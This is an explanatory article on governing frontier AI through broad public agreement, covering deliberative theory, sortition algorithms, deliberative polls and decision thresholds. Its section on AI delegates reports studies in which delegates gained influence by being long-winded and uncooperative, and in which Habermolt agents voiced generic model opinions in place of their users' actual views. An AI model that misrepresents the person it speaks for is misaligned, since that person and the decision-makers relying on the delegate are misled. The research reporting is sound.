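# Governing advanced AI by broad agreement among those it affects

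## What it means to govern AI by broad agreement

Governing AI by broad agreement means settling the main questions about powerful AI systems through procedures whose results most of the affected people can accept, rather than leaving those questions to the companies that build the systems or to one or two governments. Heads of AI companies have endorsed versions of the idea. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models and spoke of "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the leading developers needed to pace themselves, according to Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). Company documents such as OpenAI's "Our principles" contain similar language. Anyone turning the idea into a procedure has to specify what people would be agreeing on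 and whose agreement counts, and needs a reason for wanting agreement.

### Basic terms

A *stakeholder* in a decision is a person or group that the decision affects, or that has the power to affect it. If a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars, the shopkeepers are stakeholders, and so are the residents of the side streets that would take the diverted traffic. The council is also a stakeholder because it has the power to order the closure.

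*Consensus* is agreement wide enough that no substantial group still objects, which makes it weaker than unanimity and stronger than a majority. If 60 per cent of a town favours closing a street to cars but nearly every shopkeeper opposes it, there is a majority but no consensus. If the council then promises morning deliveries and all but two of the shopkeepers accept the closure, the town has reached consensus, though not unanimity. Who benefits from a consensus requirement depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if no agreement is reached. In the town, the street stays open to cars, so anyone who prefers it that way can win by refusing to agree. With AI, the default is usually that development continues, so requiring consensus before any restriction favours developers. Requiring consensus before anything is built would favour objectors, because development could not proceed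 without their agreement.

*Deliberation* is discussion in which people hear evidence, give reasons and may change their minds before a decision. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) defines it more briefly as the weighing of reasons, either alone or in a group. Residents deliberate about the high street if they spend an evening questioning a traffic engineer and learning from the baker when the flour arrives before they say what they think, but not if they only answer a telephone poll.

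*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as AI advances. *Superintelligence* means AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it cannot draft a lease or plan a clinical trial.

### Four decisions

"Giving the public a say over AI" can refer to at least four decisions, and a person may reasonably want a say in some but not others.

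The most basic decision is whether to build a given system at all. Societies sometimes refuse a technology outright, as many countries have done with human reproductive cloning. At present, the executives and boards of AI developers make this decision, with their investors' money, unless a government steps in. The Statement on Superintelligence is a public call to hold off on building superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

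How fast to advance AI is a separate decision. Someone can be glad that a new drug exists and still want longer trials. According to Landemore and Tang, the pace is controlled by the heads of the leading laboratories and by the US and Chinese governments, each of which has reason to fear slowing down first. Other people have opinions about the pace but little power over it. For example, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

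Governing AI also includes deciding how models already in use should behave. Should a chatbot give a fifteen-year-old dieting advice? Should it argue for one side of an election if a user asks? Developers answer such questions in *behaviour documents*, written accounts of how a model should act. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team at Anthropic wrote the version of Claude's constitution published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Such documents can affect many people, as OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026.

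The last decision is who receives the benefits. Companies partly decide this through their prices, the products they build and the countries they serve, and governments partly decide it through taxes, patents and public spending. "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement of July 2026, urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Over 200 specialists in economics and AI signed it, including 17 Nobel prize winners. Landemore objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary, with no part in steering AI.

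These decisions also differ in how easy they are to undo. A developer can revise a behaviour document a month later, but it may be impossible to recall a superintelligent system. That is a reason to seek wider agreement before building one than before changing how a chatbot talks about diets.

### The argument from legitimacy

One reason to seek broad agreement is that people bound by a rule should be able to accept the reasons for it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made this idea into a test called the discourse principle. It holds that a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, meaning a reasoned discussion of what to do (Habermas 1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the conditions such a discussion must meet. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce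 any claim, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No one may use coercion, inside or outside the discussion, to stop others from doing so. Habermas first offered the principle in 1983 as part of a theory of morality, and by 1992 he had widened it to cover all norms of action, moral or not.

Habermas's test is whether everyone affected by a norm could accept it. Nobody can hold a discussion with all of those people, so he allows the people who are present to put themselves in the position of those who are absent. Some critics think this concession erases the difference between his test and Immanuel Kant's, which one person can carry out alone by asking whether a rule could hold for everybody. Habermas, however, held that in societies where people's lives and interests differ widely, each person has to test the norm from their own understanding of the world, because no one else can reliably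 imagine it for them. On a looser reading of his principle, it might be enough for a small team at an AI company to sincerely ask what all its users could accept.

The American political philosopher John Rawls derived a related test from the need to justify coercion. He argued that political power needs justifying because it "is always coercive power", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* reproduces his liberal principle of legitimacy. Under this principle, the use of political power is proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, are reasonably able to endorse in the light of ideals acceptable to their common human reason. Since reasonable people hold different religions and philosophies, no single religion or philosophy can supply the justification.

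Rawls was writing about states and constitutions, and his principle does not transfer to every decision about AI. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's rules can switch to another, but no one can opt out of a world in which somebody else has built superintelligence, or has built it too quickly. The argument from legitimacy is therefore strongest for decisions about whether to build superintelligence and how fast, and weakest for decisions about how one of several models behaves. Both philosophers ask what people could accept under good conditions, which a head count alone cannot establish. Neither requires that everyone actually agree.

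The standing objection is that people do not enter a discussion as equals. Lynn Sanders argued in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that some citizens are better than others at the calm, reasoned style that deliberation rewards, and that some "might be ignored no matter how good their reasons are" (quoted by the civic-studies scholar Peter Levine). Iris Marion Young called this problem internal exclusion. Chambers explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (2007) that a person can join the discussion and still go unheard because the others discount how he or she talks.

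Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, tested the empirical part of this objection. Much of the earlier evidence came from juries, where men and people of higher status talk more. Siu examined five American Deliberative Polls held between 2002 and 2005. In these polls, a representative sample of people discuss an issue in moderated small groups, question experts, and fill in the same survey before and after. Across 1,474 participants in 99 groups, men and women did not differ significantly in minutes used, words spoken or statements made. Siu then asked whether groups moved towards the opinions of their more privileged members. About half did. The average share was 0.515 for movement towards men's views, 0.484 towards white participants' views and 0.526 towards the views of people on higher incomes. The results for education give the objection the most support, with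 an average of 0.542 and a high of 0.714.

So a moderator and a speaking queue can apparently remove much of the advantage that Sanders feared, but not all of it. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that even procedures that look equal leave some of the inequality in place, and Siu's measures would not detect bias in the organisers' choice of topics. The problem can also arise among AI delegates, which interview a person and then take part in discussions on that person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 simulated discussions among such delegates. Those instructed to write longer messages, or to cooperate less, pulled the group's decision closer to what their own person wanted.

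### The argument from knowledge

A second case for wide participation, independent of rights, is that a varied group will often find better answers than a small set of experts. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) argues that the quality of a democratic decision depends more on how differently the participants think than on how able each one is.

This is a stronger claim than Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if each voter is slightly more likely than not to pick the better of two options, and the voters judge independently, a majority is much more reliable than any one of them. With 101 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure passes 99.9 per cent. The theorem doesn't require voters to talk to each other. But if the average voter is slightly worse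 than a coin toss, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. The theorem also assumes independent judgment, and people who read the same news do not judge independently.

Landemore's argument relies on discussion instead. When several people work on a hard problem, each has a few habitual ways of improving on a first attempt, and each eventually gets stuck. Very able people with the same training tend to get stuck in the same place, so adding another of them does not help much. Someone who thinks differently may be able to improve the answer from there and pass it back to the others. The Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem is a formal version of this reasoning.

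Young argues in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that people in different social positions know different things about how their society works, and that when they share this knowledge, they correct the bias of whichever group had defined the problem. For example, a team of engineers who can all see a doctor within the week may write a cautious rule for how an AI answers medical questions without knowing how it affects a patient who has no doctor.

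Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, raises the most serious difficulty. The theorem assumes an "oracle", meaning that everybody recognises a better answer when someone proposes it. On complex political questions, people often cannot. In Benson's replacement model, which drops this assumption, each additional person who thinks in a way already represented in the group adds less than the one before.

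Benson concludes that diversity still helps with complex problems, and that choosing participants by lot captures it better than elections or rule by the knowledgeable. But the benefits of diversity are not enough on their own to show that democratic deliberation beats every undemocratic alternative. Other writers sometimes overstate this limit as a finding that diversity stops helping once problems get complicated. For AI, the argument from knowledge is a good reason to add outsiders to a group of experts, but a poor one for dismissing the experts.

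### The argument from compliance

The third argument is that people are more likely to keep rules they helped to make. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, report from earlier research that citizens are more willing to accept even unfavourable outcomes when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. But people who accept an outcome may not obey a rule for years when it goes against their interests. The research on citizens also doesn't cover the few developers and governments whose obedience matters most with AI.

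Public participation can still influence those parties indirectly. Landemore compares a publicly written constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce it, but a government that violates it damages its own reputation. She concedes that many of the Declaration's signatories violate it daily.

The usual objection to governing AI this way is that it takes too long. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour deliberation, call it "inherently slow" because people need time to understand one another and revise their views, so shortening the process reduces its benefit. Landemore, a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies (groups of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who study a question and make recommendations), concedes that AI may be moving too fast for several years of assemblies. She proposes starting with a quick online consultation and letting slower bodies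 correct the results. Her plan would weaken compliance in particular, since someone who has spent ten minutes answering a chatbot's questions has had little part in making the rule.

### Agreement among whom

"Broad agreement" can mean agreement among the general public, organised interests or scientists, and each group reaches it differently.

Public agreement is agreement among individuals who mostly speak for themselves. Polls measure it cheaply, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. Referendums produce a decision, and citizens' assemblies show what a cross-section of people think after studying an issue. All these procedures treat participants as equals, and organisers worry mainly about whether the sample resembles the population.

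Organised interests, such as companies, trade unions, campaign groups and ministries, usually negotiate through representatives who have instructions. A representative may accept a clause she dislikes in exchange for one she needs, and the final text depends on what each side could get by walking away. Habermas called such a settlement a compromise and distinguished it from agreement based on shared reasons. A compromise can still be stable, and it has an advantage over a public vote because the parties that sign it are often the ones that have to carry it out.

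Scientists publish results, try to reproduce one another's work and look for errors, and they come to agree when separate groups using different methods keep arriving at the same answer. They do not settle questions by bargaining, and a vote among them only records their opinions. The facts do not depend on their agreement, so an AI system is not safe just because nine people in ten believe it is. If nine scientists in ten agree that a system carries a one per cent chance of disaster, that gives them no special authority over whether everyone else should accept that chance.

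*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the work between assemblies and specialists. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and later to judging whether institutions acted properly. Diagnosing a technical failure calls for specialists who can move quickly and handle sensitive information. Emergencies need both, and Xiyue suggests that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance so that officials can act fast within them.

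## Who takes part, and what discussion changes

Somebody has to choose who will speak for the public before it can agree on anything about AI. An organiser can admit whoever turns up, invite organisations, ask a company's customers, select people by lottery, or let AI agents take part on people's behalf. Each method leaves out different people, and sometimes those people would have changed the result.

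### Open calls, invited organisations and users

The simplest method is an open call. Engaged California, a state programme that collects residents' views online, ran a questionnaire on AI and work from 7 May to 2 July 2026, according to its *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Any resident could sign up, describe how AI affected their job and suggest what the government should do. In October the governor announced the programme's report on AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

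The announcement gives no number of participants, but even a very large number would not solve the main problem, which is that people who answer an open call have heard about it, have time to spare and usually care about the subject already. "The most support" therefore means the most support among these people. As a partial remedy, California planned to have a smaller group resembling the state's workforce discuss the ideas live afterwards (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). This should bring in some of the workers who missed the call, but a group modelled on the workforce has no obvious place for pensioners or for students who have yet to find a first job.

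Organisations know things that an individual volunteer rarely does, and they can still check a year later whether a company kept its promise. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists two non-profits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, among the groups that checked the briefing papers for balance and accuracy. Some of the outside reviewers also answered participants' questions. The reviewers were not among the 503 participants, but they had a good deal of influence over what the participants read and heard.

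A freelance translator who has lost clients to AI and belongs to no union is unlikely to get that kind of invitation. The host also decides which organisations to take seriously and how to use ordinary people's views alongside theirs. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes public feedback as a complement to the advice the company already gets from experts, academics and other stakeholders.

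A company can also consult the users of its product, who are easy to reach and know how it behaves, but they have already decided that it is worth using. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares users with non-users among participants from the general public, about 60 per cent of whom had used ChatGPT beforehand. Where the two groups differed, the non-users were generally more cautious, and they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. After a weekend of discussion, the gaps had mostly narrowed, with each group moving towards the other. If Meta had consulted only users, it would have started from the more permissive opinions and left out the people who may have tempered them.

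Some of the people most affected by AI are not users. If a landlord's software rejects a tenant's application, the landlord is the user, so a survey inside the product would never reach the tenant.

### Sortition

Sortition avoids these problems by inviting people who have not come forward. The organiser writes to a large random sample of the population, and those willing to take part form a pool. The organiser sets quotas so that the panel will resemble the population in traits such as age and education. A computer then draws the panel by lot from the pool, within those quotas. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives the example of a panel of 100 that must include between 20 and 23 members with a college degree and exactly 50 women.

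Snohomish County in Washington State used the method in spring 2026 for an assembly on how its government should use AI. Civic Genius, the non-profit that recruited the members, mailed 15,000 letters to addresses from the voter file and tax records, according to the public-management writers Barrett and Greene. Those lists miss people without a permanent address, so its staff delivered about 250 more letters by hand to social service organizations and care providers.

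Suppose that 100 people volunteer for a 10-person panel, and 80 of them have degrees while 20 do not. Half the local population has a degree, so the organiser sets a quota of five graduates and five non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 5/80 (6.25 per cent) chance of being selected, and each non-graduate has a 5/20 (25 per cent) chance. Without the quota, everybody would have had a 10 per cent chance, and the average panel would have had eight graduates and two non-graduates.

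It may seem unfair that one volunteer has four times the chance of another. But the quota makes up for an earlier imbalance. Say the organiser sent 10,000 letters, half of them to graduates. Then 1.6 per cent of the graduates volunteered (80 out of 5,000) and only 0.4 per cent of the non-graduates (20 out of 5,000). Multiplying each group's rate of volunteering by its chance in the lottery gives the same answer for both:

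- graduates: 1.6% × 6.25% = 0.1%
- non-graduates: 0.4% × 25% = 0.1%

On average, then, a person in either group had a one in a thousand chance of ending up on the panel, the same as if the organiser had drawn 10 names from all 10,000 and everyone had said yes. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) takes this equal chance as the ideal, with each member of a population of size *n* having a *k/n* chance of joining a panel of size *k*.

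The averages include people who would never volunteer, whose chance of being selected is zero. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, objects that the volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only "supposedly" make up for it. This seems right. In the example, the five non-graduates on the panel come from the 0.4 per cent who wanted to spend their weekends on AI policy, and they may think about AI quite differently from the 99.6 per cent who did not respond to the letter. An organiser can also ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and set quotas for them, but this corrects only for the attitudes the organiser thought to ask about.

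### Fair selection algorithms

The lottery is easy to run with a single quota, but with five or six, many volunteers have rare combinations of traits, and the choice of algorithm can affect their chances of being chosen. Older programs filled the seats greedily, taking whatever looked best at each step. They didn't guarantee anyone a minimum chance of selection, and *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias* warns that they could give everyone with a particular combination of traits a very low chance.

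Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, address the conflict between making a panel representative of the population and giving individuals equal chances of joining it. An organiser can't fully do both, because some groups volunteer more than others. Their algorithms make the chances as equal as the quotas for representation allow. By the time the paper came out, organisers had used one of the algorithms to select more than 40 assemblies. On data from ten assemblies, Flanigan and colleagues found that this algorithm gave substantially fairer chances than the previous standard method.

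"As close to equal as possible" can mean several things, as a second quota in the same example shows. The organiser now also wants five people under 50 and five over. Of the 80 graduates, 40 are under 50 and 40 are over. Of the 20 non-graduates, 19 are over 50 and one, Rosa, is under. If Rosa is chosen, the other four non-graduates are all older, so the panel needs four younger graduates and one older one. If she isn't, all five non-graduates are older, so all five graduates must be younger. The 40 older graduates can therefore be chosen only if Rosa is.

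The Leximin rule makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible. *Maximally Random Sortition* proposes maximum entropy, which in this case makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. The three rules give each volunteer the following chances.

| Volunteers | Leximin | Minimax | Maximum entropy |
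|---|---|---|---|
| 40 younger graduates | 10% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| 40 older graduates | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 19 older non-graduates | 21.1% | 25% | 22.9% |
| Rosa | 100% | 25% | 64.9% |

Leximin gives the older graduates four times the chance that Minimax does, but only by guaranteeing Rosa a seat. That guarantee also gives volunteers a reason to lie, since anyone who guesses which combination is scarce can claim to have it. Minimax removes most of that incentive, but *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) found that on real pools it often leaves many people with no chance of selection. A later algorithm, Goldilocks, is designed to avoid both very high and very low chances. Maximum entropy is attractive because the quotas alone determine everyone's chances, so the organiser has to justify only the quotas.

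None of these methods can make the people selected attend. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that panel members often drop out on or around the first day, which can leave the panel too small or upset its balance. If Rosa has to stay at home with a sick child, nobody else in the pool can replace her. Snohomish County's panel probably lost members this way. Barrett and Greene write that Civic Genius chose 40 residents and that most took part, while the public radio station KNKX reports in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) that 29 met.

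### What discussion did to opinions about AI

The most detailed figures on opinion change come from Meta's second Community Forum, held with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team in October 2023. Participants discussed what principles should guide chatbots in dealing with their users. YouGov, a polling firm, surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those interested and assigned another 1,502 to a control group that would complete two surveys without any discussion. The discussion drew 1,545 people, about one in eleven of those YouGov surveyed, and 1,108 controls completed the second survey.

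The event was a deliberative poll held in two online sessions over one weekend. Participants worked through 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, in small video groups. Software replaced the human moderator. It managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not spoken and stepped in when someone was uncivil. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that sent an observer, describes one group discussing whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots. The first speaker had no objection as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Another found the idea creepy, but on reflection thought it might do less harm than prostitution.

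Chang and colleagues give these percentages for participants before and after the weekend:

| Country | Had used ChatGPT or similar, before | After | AI has a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 62.0 | 74.3 | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| Germany | 61.7 | 69.0 | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Spain | 64.2 | 73.6 | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| United States | 59.5 | 71.3 | 49.8 | 54.4 |

Participants in all four countries came to think better of AI, but they also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, and by 3 or 4 points in Brazil and Germany. Fewer people believed that chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically, though the share fell by 7.1 points in Brazil and only 0.7 in the United States. Other opinions barely moved, which the Stanford team also regards as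 a finding because people kept those views after hearing the case against them.

These numbers have several limitations. They measure changes among participants without subtracting changes in the control group over the same weeks. ChatGPT was less than a year old and constantly in the news, so some people would have tried it that month anyway. The control group is also an imperfect comparison. Nearly three quarters of the controls completed their second survey, while only 39 per cent of the people invited to the discussion attended, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be easier to interest in them. Finally, an AI company paid for the event, and participants liked AI more afterwards. An outside committee vetted the briefing papers, which gives some protection, but a different set of papers might have changed people's views differently.

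The report calls the participants highly representative of their countries. YouGov's weighting partly supports this, because it counts the survey answers of underrepresented groups more heavily until the totals match the population on age, gender and education. But YouGov applies the weights after the discussions, so they can't change who took part. About four of Spain's 414 participants had no more than primary schooling, so most of the small discussion groups there would have included nobody with so little schooling.

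Meta's next forum, in October 2024, moved to India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *Community Forums* reports that 887 people discussed how far AI agents should act on their own initiative and tailor themselves to the user. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that chatbot use rose here too, in Turkey from nearly 70 per cent to 84 per cent. A forum evidently introduces some people to the product they are discussing. That probably makes their opinions better informed, but it also makes the group less like the population it came from.

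The 503 participants in the November 2025 industry forum, from the United States and India, reached more specific conclusions. They were happy to give AI agents repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of giving them medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds a finding that a product team could act on: people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it, not by guessing from their language or location. Neither Meta's summary nor Stanford's compares opinions before and after discussion, so the summaries are better evidence of what people concluded than of how discussion changed their opinions. The six companies did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

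In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also ran a deliberative poll on the kind of problem the tenant faces. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes its discussions of Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups strengthen the design, but the Colorado sample is small. Even if it were perfectly random, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A sample of that size can reveal a very large majority but is too small to detect shifts of the size that Meta's forum produced.

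Citizens' assemblies give people much more time. Snohomish County's met over three weekends. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports more than 1,000 hours of collective work, or roughly 25 to 35 hours per member, depending on which headcount is right. The members considered more than 50 proposals and approved 35 of them "with strong consensus". The county council received the final report on 8 July 2026. Its recommendations include training for county staff and regular reports to residents, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Members rejected 15 or more proposals, which is a modest sign that they were judging them and not just approving whatever they were shown. An assembly like this has no control group, so nobody can say how much its members' final views differed from those their neighbours would have reached.

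Some of the effect of a deliberative poll may not depend on meeting other people. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment with over 4,000 Americans. Most discussed a policy question, such as tax reform, with one of six AI models, while a control group chatted to a model about travel. The shifts in opinion tended to go in the same direction as those in four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. One explanation is that people in a deliberative poll change their minds largely because of information and argument, which a machine can also supply. But a machine can't supply a particular neighbour's experience, or the knowledge that people unlike oneself have agreed to the same thing.

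### AI delegates

Even a well-run assembly involves only a few dozen people and takes up several weekends for each of them. An AI delegate would let someone take part in many more discussions after giving a single interview. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the idea on both real and simulated people.

In the simulations, five delegates discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities, such as ways of dealing with deepfakes. The researchers first had delegates write rules in ordinary language, but in all 1,000 of those discussions the delegates agreed at the earliest possible moment. The researchers then switched to having them divide a budget, which forced them to disagree.

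Anthis and colleagues measured a delegate's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one wanted by the person it represented. If she wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, then 10 per cent of the money has gone somewhere she didn't want it, and the match is 90 out of 100. Delegates gained influence if they wrote long messages, were uncooperative, spoke later in each round or asked for specific percentages. Exaggerating the percentages worked less well than stating them honestly. Delegates built on Claude Opus 5 gained more influence than those built on four rival models, while those built on Mistral Large gained less.

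A repeat of the experiment with Google's Gemini models shows roughly how large these effects are. People's wishes matched their own group's budget by 75.0 points on average, against 68.8 for groups in which they had no delegate, so having a delegate added about 6 points. Every extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. If that effect is steady across the range, going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having a delegate. Going from the most to the least cooperative setting would add about 3. Users who learned this would presumably tell their delegates to be long-winded and stubborn, and those who didn't would lose out.

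The study with real people had 746 participants, each of whom tried three procedures in random order. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In another, an AI delegate interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average, the delegate 6.9 and the single model 6.1.

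The researchers report that delegates "recovered 68%" of the gap in satisfaction between the least popular procedure, the single model, and the most popular, speaking for oneself. On a standard satisfaction questionnaire, speaking for oneself scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single model and using a delegate scored 0.26 above it, which is 68 per cent of 0.38. This doesn't mean that 68 per cent of people were satisfied, or that a delegate is 68 per cent as good as being there.

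The figure also depends on the measure. On the 1 to 10 scale, delegates closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or 53 per cent. On the ratings that people gave during the discussions, they closed about 40 per cent. Delegates did better on fairness, where they closed 82 per cent of the gap and the remaining difference from speaking for oneself was not statistically significant.

The discussion people preferred was with four machines, and no group in the study included more than one human. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people instead, participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring a delegate. They also changed their minds slightly more when they spoke for themselves, moving 15.4 per cent of their own budget afterwards, compared with 13.9 per cent with a delegate. Some resented how agreeable their delegates were, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".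 Four in five were at least moderately worried that somebody could manipulate such a system.

Participants in that study had just told the delegate what they thought about the topic. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where delegates often work without being told this first. A Habermolt agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions by itself whenever it judges that it knows the user well enough. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements that agents have proposed. The statement that does best in head-to-head comparisons becomes the group's position, a goal Habermolt shares with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for human groups. Users can correct anything their agent has written. At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

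The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, where 1 means practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes on the user alone averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Most likely, agents that lacked information about their users' views wrote what their models would have produced anyway. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed topic interviews. Agents from outside the site presumably ran on a wider mix of models, but their opinions were just as alike.

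If 54 delegates agree because they run on similar models, the result looks like a consensus among 54 people but may reflect the views of very few of them. The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated how easily a policymaker could act on them, giving average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5.

Users could have caught the errors, but they seldom looked. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one, even though Habermolt sent a weekly email pointing to the agent's riskiest recent claim. The similarity scores make it unlikely that the other 83 were all content. A correction applies only to future discussions, so a user whose agent has misrepresented her in twenty places has to find and fix all twenty. Together, the two studies suggest that a delegate is most trustworthy just after interviewing someone about the exact question at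 hand, which is also when it saves that person the least time.

### People who cannot attend

Some people will be absent however the organiser recruits. Meta's 2023 forum took only adults, although teenagers also use chatbots and are affected by rules about what chatbots may tell them. Meta also chose the four countries where it took place, all of which had many Meta users. Extra effort can bring in some of the missing groups, as Snohomish County's hand-delivered letters were meant to do. Non-users need their own quota, or should at least be counted, since the evidence from Meta's forum is that they start out with different views. Whole countries that are left out have to be included through institutions. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing its plans in 2026, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be part of international AI governance, and Landemore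 has proposed a global assembly on the pace of AI.

Future generations are harder to include because nobody can consult them. One approach is to appoint a guardian, such as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews whether public bodies are taking account of people not yet born. Another is role play, as in the Japanese town of Yahaba, which in 2015 asked some residents to debate local policy as if they were living there in 2060. A citizens' assembly on AI could reserve seats for people in either role. But these people would all be alive now, and they can be wrong about what future generations will want, with nobody from those generations able to object.

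An AI delegate for the unborn would have the same weakness, but worse. Anthis and colleagues note that delegates could represent communities or viewpoints as well as individuals, so one would be easy to build. But a delegate gets its authority from an interview and from a person who can read what it said and correct it. Low and colleagues criticise simulated populations for lacking this, and future people can provide neither. A simulated citizen of 2060 might still raise considerations that others in the room had overlooked, but its vote should not count towards a consensus.

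## Finding and measuring agreement

After a group has discussed a question, somebody has to apply a *decision rule* to determine whether its members agree. The rule might require a majority, two thirds or no sustained objection. Depending on the rule, the same opinions can lead to a restriction on AI or to none.

### Majorities, supermajorities and unanimity

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to limit the training of frontier models, and 60 are in favour. The limit passes under majority rule but fails under a *supermajority* rule that requires two thirds, so development continues. If a limit were already in force and lifting it took two thirds, the same voters would leave it in place, because only 40 want to lift it. In both cases the default stays because fewer than two thirds want to change it, and 34 votes would be enough to keep it.

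Majority rule doesn't favour the default in this way. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. The usual defence of a higher threshold, which goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, is that wrongly approving a proposal may be much worse than wrongly rejecting it. It should be hard for a jury to convict, for example, because punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. But people disagree about which mistake is worse with AI. Those who fear an irreversible disaster want a high threshold for building superintelligence, and those who think delay will cause deaths want a high threshold for restricting it. An argument about the threshold can therefore easily repeat the original argument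 about AI.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out how high a threshold a person should want in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the harms a person expects from decisions that others make against his or her interests. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, since nobody would consent to a harmful decision. *Decision costs* are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement, and they rise with the threshold. The best rule for that person is the one with the lowest total. Here is an example with invented numbers:

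| Share that must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Two thirds | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Nine tenths | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Everyone | 0 | 150 | 150 |

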